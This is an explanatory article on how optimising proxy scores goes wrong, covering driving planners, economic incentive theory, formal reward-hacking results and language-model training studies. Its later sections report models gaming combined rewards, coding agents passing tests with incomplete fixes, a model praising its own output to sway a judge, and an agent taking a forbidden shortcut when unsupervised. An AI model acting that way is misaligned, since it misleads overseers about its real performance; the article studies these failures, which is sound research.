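Qwen-Drive's failures seem to involve repeated replanning. When the researchers kept its first plan for the whole run, switching to playback changed the optimised planner's score by only half a point. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 percent of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. All seven revisions raised the speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for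 the imitation version. In one case, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

Playback moves the car unrealistically, so these losses don't predict crashes on real roads. Zhu and colleagues point out that a benchmark isn't flawed just because its controller makes a planner work well. The results with the controller are good evidence for training on the score, because all five planners improved while replanning from new images. Driving direction also improved, from 93 to 99 for the small ReCogDrive and from 95 to 99 for the large one, even though the score gives it no weight.

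The playback results still matter to anyone using these planners with a different controller. The scenes were short, came from cases where another planner had failed, and had traffic that didn't react to the car. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the planned motion caused the reversals.

### Better driving in a separate simulator

A stronger test is to train on one score and measure driving in a different setting. HUGSIM is a photorealistic closed-loop simulator whose driving score combines the share of the route completed with the quality of the driving. Quality includes collisions, time to collision and comfort, so the score overlaps with the PDM Score, but in HUGSIM mistakes can build up over a longer drive.

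*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports HUGSIM results for two versions of a planner called DrivoR. One learns to output a single path that matches the human driver's. The other produces many paths and uses a network that predicts their subscores to choose one. The copying version scored 20.7 and the scoring version 35.7. Having several paths to choose from may account for some of that gain.

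Rowe and colleagues also trained planners without using human paths as targets. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulator filled with copies of the teacher, using a weighted sum of rewards for things like avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then taught DrivoR to imitate the teacher from images. The single-path version's score rose from 20.7 to 33.2. A combined reward can therefore produce driving skills that carry over to another simulator, although practice in reacting to other cars may have mattered more than the choice of reward.

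In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the human path and added alternatives. For each training scene, they bent the human's path in many ways, simulated the results, and selected varied paths that scored at least 95 and passed further checks, including one on driving direction. This produced 2.61 million extra training paths. In 55 percent of the scenes with such paths, at least one scored higher than the human's.

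The DriveSTA planner scored 44.0 on HUGSIM, compared with 39.4 for the next-best planner trained on a similar amount of data. On NAVSIM, adding the alternative paths raised the PDM Score by 0.64 points with the rest of the scoring method unchanged. There was no such comparison on HUGSIM, so we can't tell how much of the HUGSIM result came from the alternative paths.

DriveSTA also had trouble with consistency between plans. Training on more than twice as many scenes raised its version 2 score from 50.8 to 56.1 on the harder test set, but extended comfort on the synthetic scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Rao and colleagues note that during training they rate each plan separately and do nothing to keep successive plans consistent.

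### Keeping the planner close to human paths

Many developers now combine the PDM Score with a reward for staying near the human's path, which brings back positional error, the metric that the PDM Score had replaced. *FactorDrive* (2026) gives the two equal weight and measures distance at all eight points of the plan. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) measures distance only at the endpoint and gives full marks if the plan ends within 2 m of the human's. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) trains on the PDM Score first, then switches to a reward for safety and closeness to the human's endpoint.

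A reward based only on the endpoint doesn't penalize weaving along the way. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a similar gap in another driving score, which compares the plan with paths rated by people, but only checks positions at three and five seconds. The paper's training reward also checks positions at one, two and four seconds, while the final evaluation uses the official score unchanged.

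In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a planner that proposes 64 paths. Training requires at least one to stay close to the human driver's path while others move towards high-scoring alternatives. A penalty stops the proposals from changing too quickly. They warn that a planner trained to directly maximise the output of a learned scoring network can exploit the network's errors.

In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a planner that takes a target score as an input. High-scoring plans are often only just safe, for example because they make as much progress as possible without failing a gate. Asking the planner for a higher score initially made its overall performance worse, because it sacrificed safety for progress. To address this, the researchers trained it on safety information for each moment of the plan instead of a single pass or fail, and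 added a little noise to the progress and overall scores.

Using human paths doesn't guarantee that the gains will carry over to playback. Qwen-Drive's training included a reward for staying near the human's path, and its heading jitter barely increased, but it had the largest loss under playback. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, which may explain why its plans became smoother and it kept its gains under playback. Zhu and colleagues treat this explanation only as a possibility, because nobody has trained the same planner with and without that restriction.

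## When does adding a second proxy help in general?

Planners trained on the combined driving scores still got worse at things those scores left out. Economists have studied the same problem in people's pay for decades, and AI researchers have since proved several general results about it. An example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate most of these results. A robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner cares equally about all three, but the robot's score may count only some.

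### The angle between a score and a goal

Write the goal as a list of what effort in each room is worth to the owner, (1,1,1). A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is (1,1,0). The economist George Baker proposed treating such lists as arrows and judging a performance measure by the angle between its arrow and the goal's. With $d$ for the goal and $y$ for the score,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d\cdot y}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

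The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case the score is useless as an incentive.

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) gives the cosine a practical meaning, since its square is the share of the best possible surplus that the score preserves. The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. Suppose effort costs the agent half its square in each task, and the owner pays a fixed rate per point. The agent then puts effort into each task in proportion to the task's weight in the score. At the best rate of pay, the surplus is $(d\cdot y)^2/(2\,y\cdot y)$. With a perfect score it would be $d\cdot d/2$, and the ratio of the two is the squared cosine.

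| Score | Cosine | Share of best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only (1,0,0) | 0.58 | 33% |
| Attic and bedroom (1,1,0) | 0.82 | 67% |
| Bedroom and kitchen (0,1,1) | 0.82 | 67% |
| Sum of the two scores above (1,2,1) | 0.94 | 89% |

The sum of the two overlapping scores counts the bedroom twice, but it is a better proxy than either score alone because it covers every room. Adding a third score for the attic and kitchen would bring the total to (2,2,2), which points in exactly the same direction as the goal.

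Adding a bedroom-only score to an attic-only score also helps, since the sum is (1,1,0) and the share rises from 33 to 67 percent, but the kitchen still gets no effort. Similarly, neither positional error nor path length measures collisions.

Adding a second score can lower the cosine with the goal. For example, adding an attic-only score to (1,1,0) gives (2,1,0), and the cosine falls from 0.82 to 0.77. We can test whether a second score could help by subtracting from the goal the part that points along the first score. For (1,1,0), this leaves (0,0,1), the kitchen. A second score is worth adding, at some weight, only if its dot product with this remainder isn't zero. An attic-only score's dot product with the remainder is zero, so its best weight is zero, however accurate it is.

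*Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows that combining enough informative measures can eliminate distortion in employees' effort, but that doing so is optimal only if the same combination also gives the most precise evaluation. Precision matters because noisy measures make pay unpredictable, and employees want compensation for that risk.

The angle can mislead if tasks interact. In an example of Budde's, only the first of two tasks has value, but the score counts both equally. The squared cosine is one half, yet the score preserves three quarters of the surplus, because each task makes the other easier and the agent should therefore do some of the second task anyway. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proves that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat every equally responsive one only if all tasks are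 equally difficult and don't affect each other. These conditions rarely hold, so the cosine is better for seeing why a second score helps than for choosing between two real scores.

### Effort drawn towards the measured tasks

In Baker's model, the robot would ignore the kitchen even without a reward for the attic. Adding that reward therefore doesn't reduce its work in the kitchen, so even a poor metric is better than none.

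Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when tasks compete for the same limited attention. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

In another example, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects those entirely. For a fixed fee, the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on courtesy, so the builder puts all their attention into speed. Holmstrom and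 Milgrom prove that the fixed fee is best here, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

By the same argument, a second bonus for tidiness would not help, because the builder would divide time between speed and tidiness and still neglect courtesy. The result changes if the tasks support each other. For example, the best bonus for basic skills is larger when teaching them makes higher-order skills easier to teach.

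A planner that has learned to imitate people already does many things that no metric scores, such as keeping to its lane, and further training on a score can undo them. A robot that starts training from nothing has no such behavior to lose.

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, recommended in *High Output Management* (1983) that managers pair indicators, so that one measures an effect and the other its likely side effect. For example, a manager who tracks how far inventory has fallen should also track how often parts run out. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully.

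There is some evidence that firms add second measures when they set pay. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, surveyed managers at car dealerships, who could receive up to three bonuses based on different measures. The main bonus was usually much larger than the others and used the best measure available. The second and third bonuses mattered more when their measures encouraged cooperation better than the main one did, and dealerships also seemed to use them to discourage manipulation. The survey is better evidence of how firms choose measures than of whether the extra bonuses work, since the researchers did not add or remove any.

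As an alternative to pairing, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker can't draw effort away from the latter.

### How far can the neglect go?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled an optimiser that keeps improving a score with limited resources. The state of the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better but uses more resources. The score counts only some of the features. They prove that when the score is as high as possible, every feature left out is at its lowest value. Otherwise, the optimiser could raise the score by lowering one of those features and using the freed resources to increase one that counts.

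Suppose the robot has 30 units of effort. Keeping a room at cleanliness level 0 takes one unit, and each further level doubles the effort. The owner wants the highest total cleanliness across the three rooms.

| Score counts | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 4.81 | 0 | 0 | 4.81 |
| Attic and bedroom | 3.86 | 3.86 | 0 | 7.72 |
| All three rooms | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 9.97 |

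Whether adding the second room's score is enough depends on the state of the house beforehand. If every room started at level 2, for a total of 6, optimising for the attic alone makes the house worse, but optimising for two rooms makes it better. If every room started at level 3, for a total of 9, optimising for either the attic alone or two rooms makes the house worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that optimisation eventually goes too far under a condition called compactness. Roughly, this condition requires that if the features keep changing indefinitely within the budget, the true value eventually falls below any chosen level.

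*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough. In the house that started at level 2, the kitchen can't fall below 0, and optimising the two-room score ends up helping. The condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can still do damage there.

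Neth proposes two replacements. Under the first, Minimal Balance, the best possible outcome always includes more than the minimum of some neglected feature, so an optimiser that maximises the proxy misses that outcome. Under the second, Actual Balance, some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and every possible outcome that reduces it to the minimum would be worse than the present. Optimising the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

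With the two-room score, the level-3 house meets the second condition, because no outcome with a neglected kitchen can total more than 7.72. The level-2 house does not meet it. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. For example, the attic-only score makes the level-2 house worse even though the condition fails, because it leads to the neglect of two rooms at once.

The model leaves out improvements that require no trade-off. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and could move to the bed. The zigzag is often like this, because straightening it can improve both position and length. However, the follower with noisy readings must trade one against the other.

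Another remedy is to change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their assumptions, an optimiser reaches the best outcome if its proxy always includes the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the other features stay fixed. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and its effect on the goal, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies has a similar limit, because they can still miss features that nobody knows how to measure.

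### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

An owner might accept a score that misses the best outcome, provided that raising the score never makes the house worse. Skalse and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

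In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the outcome worse.

Adding a second hackable score to the first can produce a score that is not hackable. Suppose the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. The attic-only score is hackable because cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 even though it cleans more rooms. The bedroom-only score is hackable for the same reason. Their sum, (1,1,0), is not hackable, because the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

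Adding a second proxy can also hurt. Adding another attic score gives (2,1,0), so the attic alone scores 2 while the bedroom and kitchen together score 1. But adding two scores that are both unhackable is always safe. If one policy is better for the goal than another, neither score is lower for it, so their sum isn't either.

Being unhackable is a modest guarantee. A robot can get full marks on (1,1,0) without ever entering the kitchen.

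Even this guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It averages 0.5 points and 1.5 rooms. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, it gets 1 point and cleans 1 room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, a proxy for a non-constant goal is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. The argument is simplest for robots that can remember the past. If the proxy is unhackable and not constant, some policy is best on both the proxy and the goal, and another is worst on both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of the two to follow.

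A third policy might have the same proxy score as a mixture with a 60 percent chance of the best policy, but the same value for the goal as a 40 percent mixture. A 50 percent mixture would then have a lower proxy score but a better outcome than the third policy, so the proxy would be hackable. To avoid this, each policy must match the same mixture on both measures, so the two rankings must be identical.

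A weighted sum of two rewards is still one reward, so the theorem applies to it too. Positional error and distance travelled both add up step by step, so a designer who combines them in a weighted sum has a single proxy, which is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. Products and minimums of two totals are not sums of this kind, but they can also have loopholes. For example, the corner-cutting follower raised its product by weaving.

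Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is deliberately strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the harm is tiny and training is very unlikely to move from one policy to the other. A designer therefore can't use the theorem to choose between one score and two, since either option will nearly always be hackable.

### Why improvement can turn into decline

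*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, the goal improves too, until the policy reaches a face of the solid. Training then turns to follow the face, and the new direction may lead away from the goal.

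A small example has the same geometry. A robot has ten minutes to clean an attic, which takes two minutes per square metre, and a bedroom, which takes one. The owner wants the largest total area cleaned, but the score gives 3 points per square metre of attic and 1 per square metre of bedroom. As training proceeds, the robot cleans more of both in a ratio of 3 to 1, until it runs out of time at 4.3 m² of attic and 1.4 m² of bedroom, a total of 5.7 m². It can still gain points by giving up 2 m² of bedroom for each extra square metre of attic. It ends with 5 m² of attic and no bedroom, so the total falls to 5 m².

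Adding a second score that gives 1 point per square metre of bedroom makes the combined weights 3 and 2, and shrinks the angle to the goal from 27 to 11 degrees. Giving up 2 m² of bedroom now loses 4 points and gains only 3, so the robot moves the other way along the time limit and ends with 10 m² of bedroom. The weights are still wrong, but this is the best possible result. A modest second score can make a large difference if it changes which way the optimiser moves along a limit.

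Karwowski and colleagues looked for declines in four kinds of small simulated environment, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each goal, they created ten proxies by blending it with another random reward in different proportions. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the problems, so it isn't an estimate for real robots. An experiment without a decline could still have ended far below the best result.

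Their remedy is to stop training early. In the cleaning example, suppose the designer knows only that the goal is within 27 degrees of the original score. Training starts in the score's direction, which is safe. When time runs out, the direction of training turns to about 82 degrees from the score, so it could be up to 109 degrees from the goal. Anything over 90 degrees can do harm, so the designer stops at 5.7 m². This avoids the fall to 5 m² but misses the 10 m² reachable with the second score.

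Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early-stopping method avoids the decline. Neth suggests a simpler version, stopping when things are getting worse, which doesn't require knowing the angle. But if the harm is delayed or affects something nobody measures, the designer may not notice it in time to stop.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure is the zigzag?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

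- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the score.
- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: an intervention changes the score without the usual effect on the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different aims, exploits the score.

The zigzag is partly an extremal failure. Ordinary vehicles that stay within a few centimetres of their targets have usually travelled about the right distance, but a fast weaver can stay that close while travelling too far. The failure is only partly extremal because the most extreme positional score, an error of exactly zero, is safe. The problem occurs when the error is small but not zero. Regressional selection can also contribute. If a weaver wins because it happened to survive longer, selection has kept the weaving by accident, although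 weaving is not random noise in the measurement.

The unrelated path resembles a type of causal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly without affecting the goal. Rocking in place until the odometer reads 100 m is a clear case. A follower that sets off in the wrong direction is a less clear case, because path length never had much connection with following the target, except among followers already trying to follow it, so optimisation had little connection to break.

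Either follower could also count as adversarial if we regard it as an agent that responds to an incentive, though that seems a poor fit for a controller with nine tuned gains. On that view, the failure is a "cobra effect", named after a story in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant say the types often occur together, and they expect similar dynamics with several metrics.

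The categories are still useful for choosing a second measure. Averaging reduces regressional error only if the two measures have different errors, and a position score and a length score calculated from the same noisy GPS readings share the errors in those readings. To counter metric manipulation, the second measure must be one that the same trick doesn't improve. For example, rocking in place increases the odometer reading without reducing the positional error.

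### Does another metric only move the loophole?

Adding a metric may only replace one loophole with another. Pairing position with length detects zigzagging but misses corner-cutting, and comparing short segments detects corner-cutting but misses stop-and-go motion. The theorem on hackability supports this concern, since it implies that almost every proxy can be gamed.

Scoring only on length leaves the worse loophole. A follower scored that way can finish far from its target, while the corner-cutter is never more than 71 cm away. An error that small would be good enough for many deliveries.

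Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, offer some support for both sides. In their model, a population does best when a certain share of it, such as 60 percent, chooses one of two actions and the rest choose the other. An agent improves itself by generating variants and keeping the one closest to a target, but the target is wrong. They prove that generating more variants gets the agent to the wrong target faster but doesn't reduce the error that remains.

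But the remaining loss depends on how wrong the target is, and for small errors it grows with the square of the error. With a target of 50 percent, the loss in growth is about 0.020 per generation. A target of 55 percent halves the error and cuts the loss by three quarters, to about 0.005.

The model also includes natural selection, an independent source of feedback that acts on real outcomes and eventually corrects the population. Selection acts in proportion to the remaining loss, so it corrects the smaller error about four times as slowly. A nearly right target therefore does less damage in each generation, but the damage lasts longer.

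Whether a smaller loophole is enough also depends on how often the score is wildly wrong. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models a score as the true value plus an independent error. If very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, stronger selection keeps producing better results. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are more common, and the true values are much less heavy-tailed, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors, and the selected options are no better on average than options chosen at random.

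Halving every error wouldn't change that result, because the huge ones would still dominate the highest scores. So a second metric needs to deal with the rare, very large errors, such as a high score for a robot that injures someone. Capping the score doesn't help if there is no limit to how bad the harm can be.

One commenter suggests averaging many evaluations to smooth out the heavy tails, but warns that independent ones are very hard to get. If only two are averaged, one enormous error can also outweigh an accurate score. Requiring a follower to pass both tests is stricter, because a bad follower then passes only if both tests are wrong about it.

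Suppose each test wrongly passes one bad follower in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, so that both tests pass only one in a million. An engineer who tries 1,000 bad followers would expect one to pass a single test and would almost certainly see none pass both. But a search of roughly a million evaluations, like Inden and Jost's, could be expected to find about one bad follower that passes both, even if it chose candidates at random. Evolution would probably find one sooner, because it builds each generation from the previous generation's highest scorers.

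## Do paired measures hold up in training language models?

A second measure often helps when developers train language models, but the models can still learn to exploit the combined score. In the experiments below, the clearest warnings of this came from measures the developers kept out of training.

### Scoring a conversation on its path, ending and length

The closest parallel to a tracking task is in *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to play the customer in chats with a company's assistant. The reference is a real customer's conversation. At each turn the customer has an intent level, from 0 for leaving the chat to 5 for giving contact details.

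The reward compares the simulated levels with the real ones. It uses dynamic time warping, the flexible matching behind nDTW, to find the smallest total difference $D$ between the two sequences. If the real conversation has $T$ turns and the simulated one has $T^*$, the path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \eta\, e^{-(D + |T^*-T|)/T}$$

The factor $\eta$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.2 if the simulated customer's level hardly changes. The full reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for ending at the right level, 0.3 for the path and 0.2 for correct formatting.

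Suppose the real customer's levels are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, and a simulated customer goes through the same levels in ten turns. $D$ is zero because the matching ignores pace, but the extra turns lower the path reward to 0.37. nDTW lacks this kind of length term, although the term here counts turns rather than movement. If the simulated customer wavered between levels, $D$ would rise.

The ending can outweigh the path in the sum. A simulated customer who gives a phone number in the first reply earns about 0.7 in total, while one who matches the real customer for four turns and then leaves earns about 0.31. This weighting may be reasonable if the ending matters most, but it makes the path a fairly weak constraint.

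Chen and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. The table shows how often the simulated customer made the same final decision as the real one, for models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Version | 7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Without the path reward | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Strict turn-by-turn matching | 77.7% | 77.6% |
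| Without reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 59.0% |

The path reward improved the final decisions, even though the ending had its own reward. But the gain was small for the larger model, and the researchers repeated only the tests, not the training. Removing the path reward also removed the turn count, but the mismatch in conversation lengths grew only slightly. The researchers never removed the turn count or the ending reward alone, so the experiment supports scoring the path but doesn't show what pairing it with length adds.

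### Passing the tests by luck

Developers usually judge coding agents by whether the final code passes its tests. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also examined the path the agents took to get there. It covered 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 software problems and classed 122 of those runs, or 10.7 percent, as "Lucky Passes". In some of these runs the agent repeated similar edits until one worked, and in others it never checked its fix.

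To assess a run, they merge other successful runs on the same problem into a map of known solutions. They then calculate four signals:

- whether the agent takes the mapped steps in roughly the right order
- how many of the mapped steps it covers
- whether it moves sensibly from exploring to editing to testing, without blind retries
- whether it does each kind of work at about the same stage as the successful runs.

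A weighted sum of the four signals ranks a passing run above a failing one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 73 percent for the individual signals. Comparing a run with the most similar successful one works slightly better, at about 80 percent, but gives less information about where the agent went wrong.

A passing run counts as "Lucky" if it scores below 47 out of 100 on a different formula, which reuses some of these signals and adds 10 points for passing the tests. The researchers chose that cutoff, so the 10.7 percent depends on their choice. They also describe 15 of the 122 runs as valid but unusual solutions, which don't seem lucky. The 41 incomplete fixes better illustrate a weak measure, since they passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part.

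The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent of its runs, the third-highest rate, but 18.7 percent of those passes were lucky. A developer who selects training examples by test results alone would include all the lucky passes.

Sahoo and colleagues scored finished runs but didn't train agents on the score. An agent trained on it might learn to run a pointless test after each edit because that looks orderly.

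### Several reward models, or a limit on each

Developers who train on a reward model have tried two older remedies for gaming. One is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the lowest. An answer overrated by only one model then gains little. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce the problem, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that gaming persists where the models share errors. If every model was trained on ratings from people who liked long answers, even the lowest score for a long, poor answer will be too high.

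The other remedy is constrained training. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) limited each reward to the point where raising it further stops improving the answers. Chaumont and Adami's 1 m cap on rewarded distance worked similarly. The developer needs some evidence from outside the rewards to decide where to set each limit.

### Good rewards that add up badly

Even accurate rewards can combine into a bad target. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each worth up to 1 point, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length.

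The model learned to give short, tidy, wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, its average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 percent. Once most of its answers were like this, it produced few correct ones to learn from.

Their remedy adjusts the weights during training. It raises the weight of any reward that is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. The table shows the results on three sets of test problems, averaged:

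| Training | Correct | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Adjusted weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% |

Equal weights still give the highest average of the three columns, so a developer who judged the models by that average would choose the one worst at mathematics.

Fixed weights that counted correctness twice as much as each other reward raised accuracy only to 45.9 percent. With those weights, a wrong answer with perfect format and length gets the same total reward as a correct answer with neither. Rewarding format and length only when the answer is correct would break the tie, but the model would then get no reward on problems it couldn't yet solve. Yuan and colleagues compared ways of setting the weights and did not test this kind of gate.

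The collapse also depended on the training algorithm and the model. With PPO, equal weights left accuracy at 54.3 percent, close to where it started. A weaker model's accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 percent with equal weights, and to 18.6 percent with adjusted weights.

Adjusting the weights mattered less when the rewards tended to rise together. In a test with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the adjustment raised the average score by only about half a point out of 100. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so even this small gain may not mean better answers.

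A poor second measure can create a new loophole. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that rewarding answers for using keywords that suggest evidence can introduce new shortcuts. A different kind of check can help close a loophole. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that praised its own output to get a higher score from the judge. One remedy was to base part of the reward on a rule-based check, which the judge's biases can't affect.

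Training on several rewards may only delay gaming. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that using several rewards to train an image generator made gaming milder and later, but that shortcuts could still dominate if training went on long enough. It recommends stopping training early as a safeguard.

Training on two aims doesn't settle how to trade them off either. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained simulated travellers to reach their destinations while avoiding billboards that other agents tried to steer them towards. Of ten successive versions, the tenth reached its destination most often, in 57.3 percent of cases, but the eighth was best at avoiding billboards, though it still passed a billboard in 70.7 percent of cases.

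### A boat that goes back and forth

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested whether standard changes to training could stop gaming. Çağatan and Zhao adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, for language models to play as text. In the puzzles that test for gaming, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

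The agent's task in the Boat Race is to complete laps of a circuit, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off it, much like Vamplew's Lego robot on its straight stretch. In the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with nearly 50 for completing laps.

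As with that robot, a path-length score wouldn't reliably help, but a measure of progress around the circuit would.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes across their puzzles:

- larger models
- credit for individual steps instead of whole runs
- prompts that encouraged exploration
- a longer record of past moves
- a bonus for varied choices.

None of the fixes reliably closed the gap between observed and hidden reward. In another puzzle, where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent, the exploration prompt only delayed the gaming. A model with 14 billion parameters showed a smaller gap there, with a hidden reward of about 25 against an observed reward of 40, but it still took the shortcut. A strong bonus for varied choices made the models produce nonsense.

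The researchers blame too little exploration, since the models settled on the first rewarded behaviour and never tried a lap. That is probably only part of the explanation. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the puzzle earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at roughly 50, but if 24 is typical of a good lap, even a model that discovered laps would have gained little extra reward by switching to them.

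Explaining the task did help. When the researchers told one untrained model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They didn't add a second reward in any of these tests, so the results show the limits of improving the training method while keeping a bad score, but leave paired scores untested.

### Changing the target during training

A model trained on a fixed score has time to find and repeat whatever that score overrates. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added new penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent answers and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could add one penalty each time, which took half a point off any answer with that habit. Penalties that no longer applied to any answer were removed.

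The researchers measured progress with outside benchmarks that played no part in the training reward. One covers mental health counselling and the other creative writing:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The penalties improved the peak results and reduced the later decline, but didn't eliminate it.

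Some of the habits would look harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, about 60 percent of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that reads one answer at a time can't penalise this repetition. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they found, but this didn't prevent gaming either. They argue that some exploitation is hard, if not impossible, to avoid when training on reward models alone, even in combination.

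Another way to change the target is to hide part of it. Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out roughly 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so the model was no longer rewarded every time it met a given criterion.

The results were checked with a stronger judge on a separate set of questions. In the science test with the largest model, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak under ordinary training, 18.0 points with 30 percent of the criteria randomly left out, and 16.4 points with 50 percent left out. The peaks were similar. In the medical test, the benefit was only 1 to 2 points late in training, and one of the smallest models didn't benefit. Random omission therefore limits the decline more than it raises the peak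 score.

### Training on a measure or holding it back

Yang and colleagues' ordinary medical run shows why a check outside training is useful. Both judges' scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31 percent, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. A developer who saw only the training judge's score would have continued the run.

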